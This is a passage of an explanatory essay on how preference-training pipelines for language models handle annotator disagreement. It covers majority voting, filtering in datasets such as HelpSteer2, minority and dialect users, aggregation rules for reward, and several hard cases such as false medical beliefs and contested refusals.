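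Sometimes a minority notices a harm that the majority misses. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fits readable rules to the safety labels of different demographic groups. Most groups had rules that flagged samples the majority had labelled safe, and a majority vote would discard those warnings. By design, the rules can only make a sample look more unsafe, so the method is much better suited to finding stricter minorities than more permissive ones.

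### Pooled training may leave the minority some weight

Ordinary training on every label doesn't remove any group's influence. A small beta can make the brief answer very rare, but the votes for it still affect the model. The premise that treating labels as noise removes a group's influence applies when developers combine labels by vote, filter them or correct them before or during training, as many do.

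*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a careful process that removed about half of the annotations for NVIDIA's dataset of the same name. At least three people rated each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. The company that supplied the annotators removed ratings from people who consistently disagreed with others. The developers also filtered the ratings much as they later did for HelpSteer3-Preference, and dropped about 10% of the samples because even the three closest ratings were more than two points apart. They acknowledged that some differences came from individual preferences, and chose the two-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise.

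In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released direct comparisons of responses from the same dataset and filtered them in a similar way. They dropped 10% of the tasks because the annotators disagreed too much, then left another 22% of the samples out of training because the average score rounded to zero. Together, these steps removed about 30% of the tasks. They reasoned that nobody could confidently estimate the true preference for such tasks, which assumes that each task has one true preference.

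Filtering raised agreement between annotators, measured by a weighted Cohen's kappa, from 0.49 to 0.84, and leaving out the zeros raised it to 0.88. Much of that rise was guaranteed, because the filter selects for agreement. If three people scored every pair at random, keeping only the pairs whose scores lay within two points of each other would still give a kappa of about 0.8. The filter would discard 72% of randomly scored pairs but discarded only 10% here, so the real annotators were clearly not guessing. But the high kappa after filtering is not evidence that the discarded labels were mistakes.

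Removing annotators for low agreement seems riskier than removing single ratings. On questions like the bread one, a careful annotator who always prefers the brief answer agrees with a random user 30% of the time. Someone who tosses a coin agrees 50% of the time, so a screen based on agreement would remove the careful annotator first. Real projects also include questions with a clear answer, which raise the careful annotator's agreement rate, but unusual tastes still lower it.

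The high-disagreement samples excluded from HelpSteer2 can be restored. Zhang and colleagues, who studied split votes, released the individual annotations with the developers' support, including those for the excluded samples. But Wang and colleagues still left such samples out of HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025.

### Who gets outvoted or left out

To measure how well majority labels represent individual annotators, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, compared each annotator's labels with the majority's in eight text-labelling tasks on hate speech, sentiment and emotion. Agreement was very low, with a kappa below 0.3, for 27 of 82 annotators on disgust and more than 450 of 1,481 on sentiment. Some of these people may have been careless, but about a third of the annotators is a large share to dismiss as noise.

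In the sentiment data, which recorded annotators' demographics, agreement with the majority averaged 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. The difference was statistically significant, but the spread within each group was about five times as large as the gap between them. If agreement is normally distributed in both groups, a random White annotator would agree with the majority more than a random Black annotator would about 55% of the time. Differences by gender and politics were not significant. So majority voting overrules many individuals, and demographics only weakly predict which ones. Ali and colleagues also found that people within each of their groups often disagreed about toxicity, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44.

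Ali and colleagues also tested how a model changes when different people label its training data. They trained seven models with DPO on feedback from one group at a time and scored the results with GPT-4o-mini. Training on women's ratings gave a toxicity score 0.035 lower than training on men's. This difference is small next to the reduction of about 0.24 from training on everyone's toxicity ratings, but it means the choice of labelers affects the model.

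They then varied how they combined the ratings:

| Handling of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
| --- | --- |
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous responses | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Some of the difference may come from the amount of data, since keeping every rating gives more training examples and requiring unanimity gives far fewer. But averaging did almost as well with a single label per response, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. One person's dissent still changes an average, though it usually doesn't change a majority label. The results give developers a reason to keep dissenting ratings even if they care only about toxicity. They don't show that the dissenters were happier with the model,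 because one judge model scored everything by its own standard.

Many people's preferences never enter the data, even as losing responses. PRISM is unusually broad, with participants born in 75 countries, but Kirk and colleagues note that its sample still skews White, Western and educated and includes only English speakers.

Other users can vote but never see the response they would choose. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, no number of comparisons will reveal this difference. The researchers sampled sets of four responses from 21 models, and on average only 15% of the sets included a response that expressed traditional rather than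 secular values. Four training and prompting methods also struggled to learn such preferences, even from PRISM's responses.

They also surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that the models' English responses matched only 41% of people's preference scores. The survey also offered an ordinary model response, and the figure leaves out every choice of it, so it may overstate how many people are dissatisfied. But this erasure happens earlier, and no method for handling losing responses can repair it, because the response these people want never enters a pair.

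### The user can ask for another style

Three bread users who get four paragraphs can type "answer in two sentences". If that always worked, a skewed default would only make them type a few extra words per question, and the last premise would be mostly false.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether models still follow such instructions after one-sided training. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable options that express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models from three families to favour one side, then used new questions to measure which side the model chose by default, whether it followed an explicit instruction to take either side, and whether it could tell which option matched which side.

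After a small part of the first pass through the data, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. Their ability to follow instructions for the other side declined more gradually, and it declined further when training held them less tightly to the original model. The decline also occurred on topics absent from training. In most failures, the model could no longer identify the matching option, so it wasn't just refusing to choose it.

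The damage was partly reversible. The researchers took Llama 3.1 models that had almost entirely stopped following such instructions and trained them briefly to recognise which option matched which value. Both recognition and instruction-following rose to over 90% on new questions, while the default largely stayed the same. The recognition questions used wording close to that of the instructions, which may account for some of the recovery.

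This is the best evidence that asking can fail because of preference training, but the setup was harsh. Every training label favoured the same side, except in some RLHF runs where the researchers deliberately flipped a share of the labels, whereas real datasets mix many aims. The decline came later in free-form answers, and some models that no longer picked the other side's option could still argue for it in their own words. Majority voting does make real data more one-sided, though. If 70% of users prefer detail on every question and the dataset records only the overall majority, the labels favour detail every time.

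Evidence from less controlled settings is mixed. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) describes models that have trouble writing as a six-year-old or a struggling student because they drift back to articulate, knowledgeable answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) put a ranking of 16 values in the system prompt and found that many models' choices then matched the ranking less well. It cites earlier work in which such prompts improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only 4% with six. This suggests that simple requests work better than complicated ones, though it isn't a direct test of restoring what a user wants, because these rankings came from the models' own stated preferences.

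When Zhang, Milli and colleagues told models to write sets of four responses that represent diverse values, the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%. The models could write such responses but rarely did so unprompted.

Reward models may be less responsive to information about the user than the models they train. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) added descriptions of a person's demographic group to the prompt and found almost no significant effect on which opinions the reward models favoured. A reward model that ignores such information will reward the same answer whoever is asking, and a language model trained on its scores could learn to give everyone that answer.

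A user also has to know what to ask for. Users can tell when an answer is too long, but those who never get a reply that fits their religion or region may conclude that the model can't write one.

### What a single model owes a minority

Even if all four premises hold for some group, a developer with one model for everyone still has to decide how much weight to give that group, and researchers disagree about the aim. Shirali and colleagues favour the highest average reward, which lets a strong preference outweigh several mild ones. MaxMin-RLHF instead prioritises the worst-off group. A third aim is to count each person equally, however strongly they feel.

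Shirali and colleagues argue for the average partly on technical grounds, since by their proof only weighted averages rank responses the same way for every set of scores that fits the labels. To see why other rules fail, suppose people who like detail score Answer A at 5 and Answer B at 2, and an equally large group that likes brevity scores them at 1 and 3. Adding 5 to both of the second group's scores fits exactly the same labels:

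| Rule | Original scores | After adding 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the groups | A wins, 3 to 2.5 | A wins, 5.5 to 5 |
| Score of the worst-off group | B wins, 2 to 1 | A wins, 5 to 2 |
| Product of the scores | B wins, 6 to 5 | A wins, 30 to 16 |

The average is safe because the constant adds the same amount to every response. With w_u for the weight of group u and c_u for its constant,

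$$\sum_u w_u\,\big(r_u(y)+c_u\big) = \sum_u w_u\,r_u(y) + \sum_u w_u\,c_u$$

and the last term doesn't depend on the response y. The theorem covers only rules that judge a response by its own scores, which leaves out the Borda count.

The proof narrows the choice but allows any weights, including weights that count a small group double. Shirali and colleagues say that unequal weights need a strong justification, but what counts as one is a question of policy. A developer who cares most about the worst-off group can also choose a common zero point, as governments do when they define a poverty line. That zero point can't be derived from the labels, but it is consistent with them. Using the average also involves a judgement, since under the Bradley-Terry model people who choose more consistently count as caring more.

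Equal say can mean that the majority gets its way every time or that each view appears in proportion to its support. Dierking and colleagues offer a way to do the latter. The developer sets a target q(s) for how often each perspective s should appear, and training maximises reward while keeping the model near the target. The best solution is

$$p(s) \;\propto\; p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\; q(s)^{\alpha}$$

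where p_RLHF(s) is how often ordinary training would produce that perspective, and α runs from 0 (ignore the target) to 1 (match it exactly). At a beta of 0.1, ordinary training on the bread votes leaves the brief answer at about 0.02%. With a 30% target, it would appear about 1% of the time at an α of 0.5 and 17% at 0.9, so a weak commitment to proportionality achieves very little here.

Their practical version matches the target across many prompts combined rather than within each prompt, and they have tested it in only two small settings. It also leaves the developer to choose the target. A proportional default helps the three users only when they happen to get the brief answer, so a model that reliably follows their instructions would probably help them more than any of these rules.

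### Five hard cases

The table assumes that the developer uses a majority vote or a filter that removes the labels in question, so the premise about lost influence holds in every row.

| Case | Is the preference real? | Does it deserve weight? | Is the user worse off and unable to fix it easily? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A taste for brevity | Usually | Yes | Worse off, but asking usually helps |
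| A dialect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A false medical belief | Often | Not for the false claim | Less satisfied, but better informed |
| A contested refusal | Often | Disputed | Yes, for the person refused |
| A careless annotator | No | Nothing to weigh | No |

Brevity is the mildest case. The brief answer is correct, so the only inconvenience for users who prefer it is having to ask for it, perhaps in every conversation. A saved setting would remove most of that inconvenience. Erasing their preference matters more if training has also made the model less likely to give a brief answer when asked, which a developer can test directly.

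Another example is a user who writes in a regional dialect and wants replies in it. If most annotators prefer the standard language, the dialect reply loses almost every comparison. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 annotators in the United States and kept only English prompts, so it would have no dissenting votes to filter out for most of the world's dialects. Asking the model to reply in dialect may not help either. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models trained mostly on standardised text often perform worse for marginalised linguistic communities. All four premises hold here, although missing training text probably harms these users more than the treatment of losing responses does.

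A person who believes that antibiotics cure colds may consistently choose the answer that says so. The developer should overrule that claim because it is false, not because the label is noise. Other parts of the preference can still be useful. Perhaps the losing answer repeated the myth but took the person's worries seriously, while the accurate one was curt. An accurate and kinder answer would then serve them better than either. But if seven of ten annotators believe the myth, the correct answer loses, and a noise filter discards the labels of the three people who were right.

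Refusals are harder because the person asking isn't the only one affected. In a pair from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response lists some, and the other says that physical discipline isn't acceptable. People may firmly prefer either response, and the pet bears the consequences. The dispute is therefore about whether the preference deserves weight, which counting votes can't resolve. Some developers may choose to refuse whenever any group thinks the model should, which gives a cautious minority a veto. The two sides also differ in their ability to correct the outcome, since a user who is refused may have no way to get the answer, while someone who wants the model to refuse other people has no instruction to give.

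Treating careless labels as noise is appropriate, because a misclick expresses no preference and removing it doesn't discard anyone's view. But these labels are hard to identify. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and scoring annotators by agreement with the majority can rank someone who answers at random above someone who disagrees after careful thought. Asking the same person again is a fairer test, because it compares their label with their own judgement instead of other people's.
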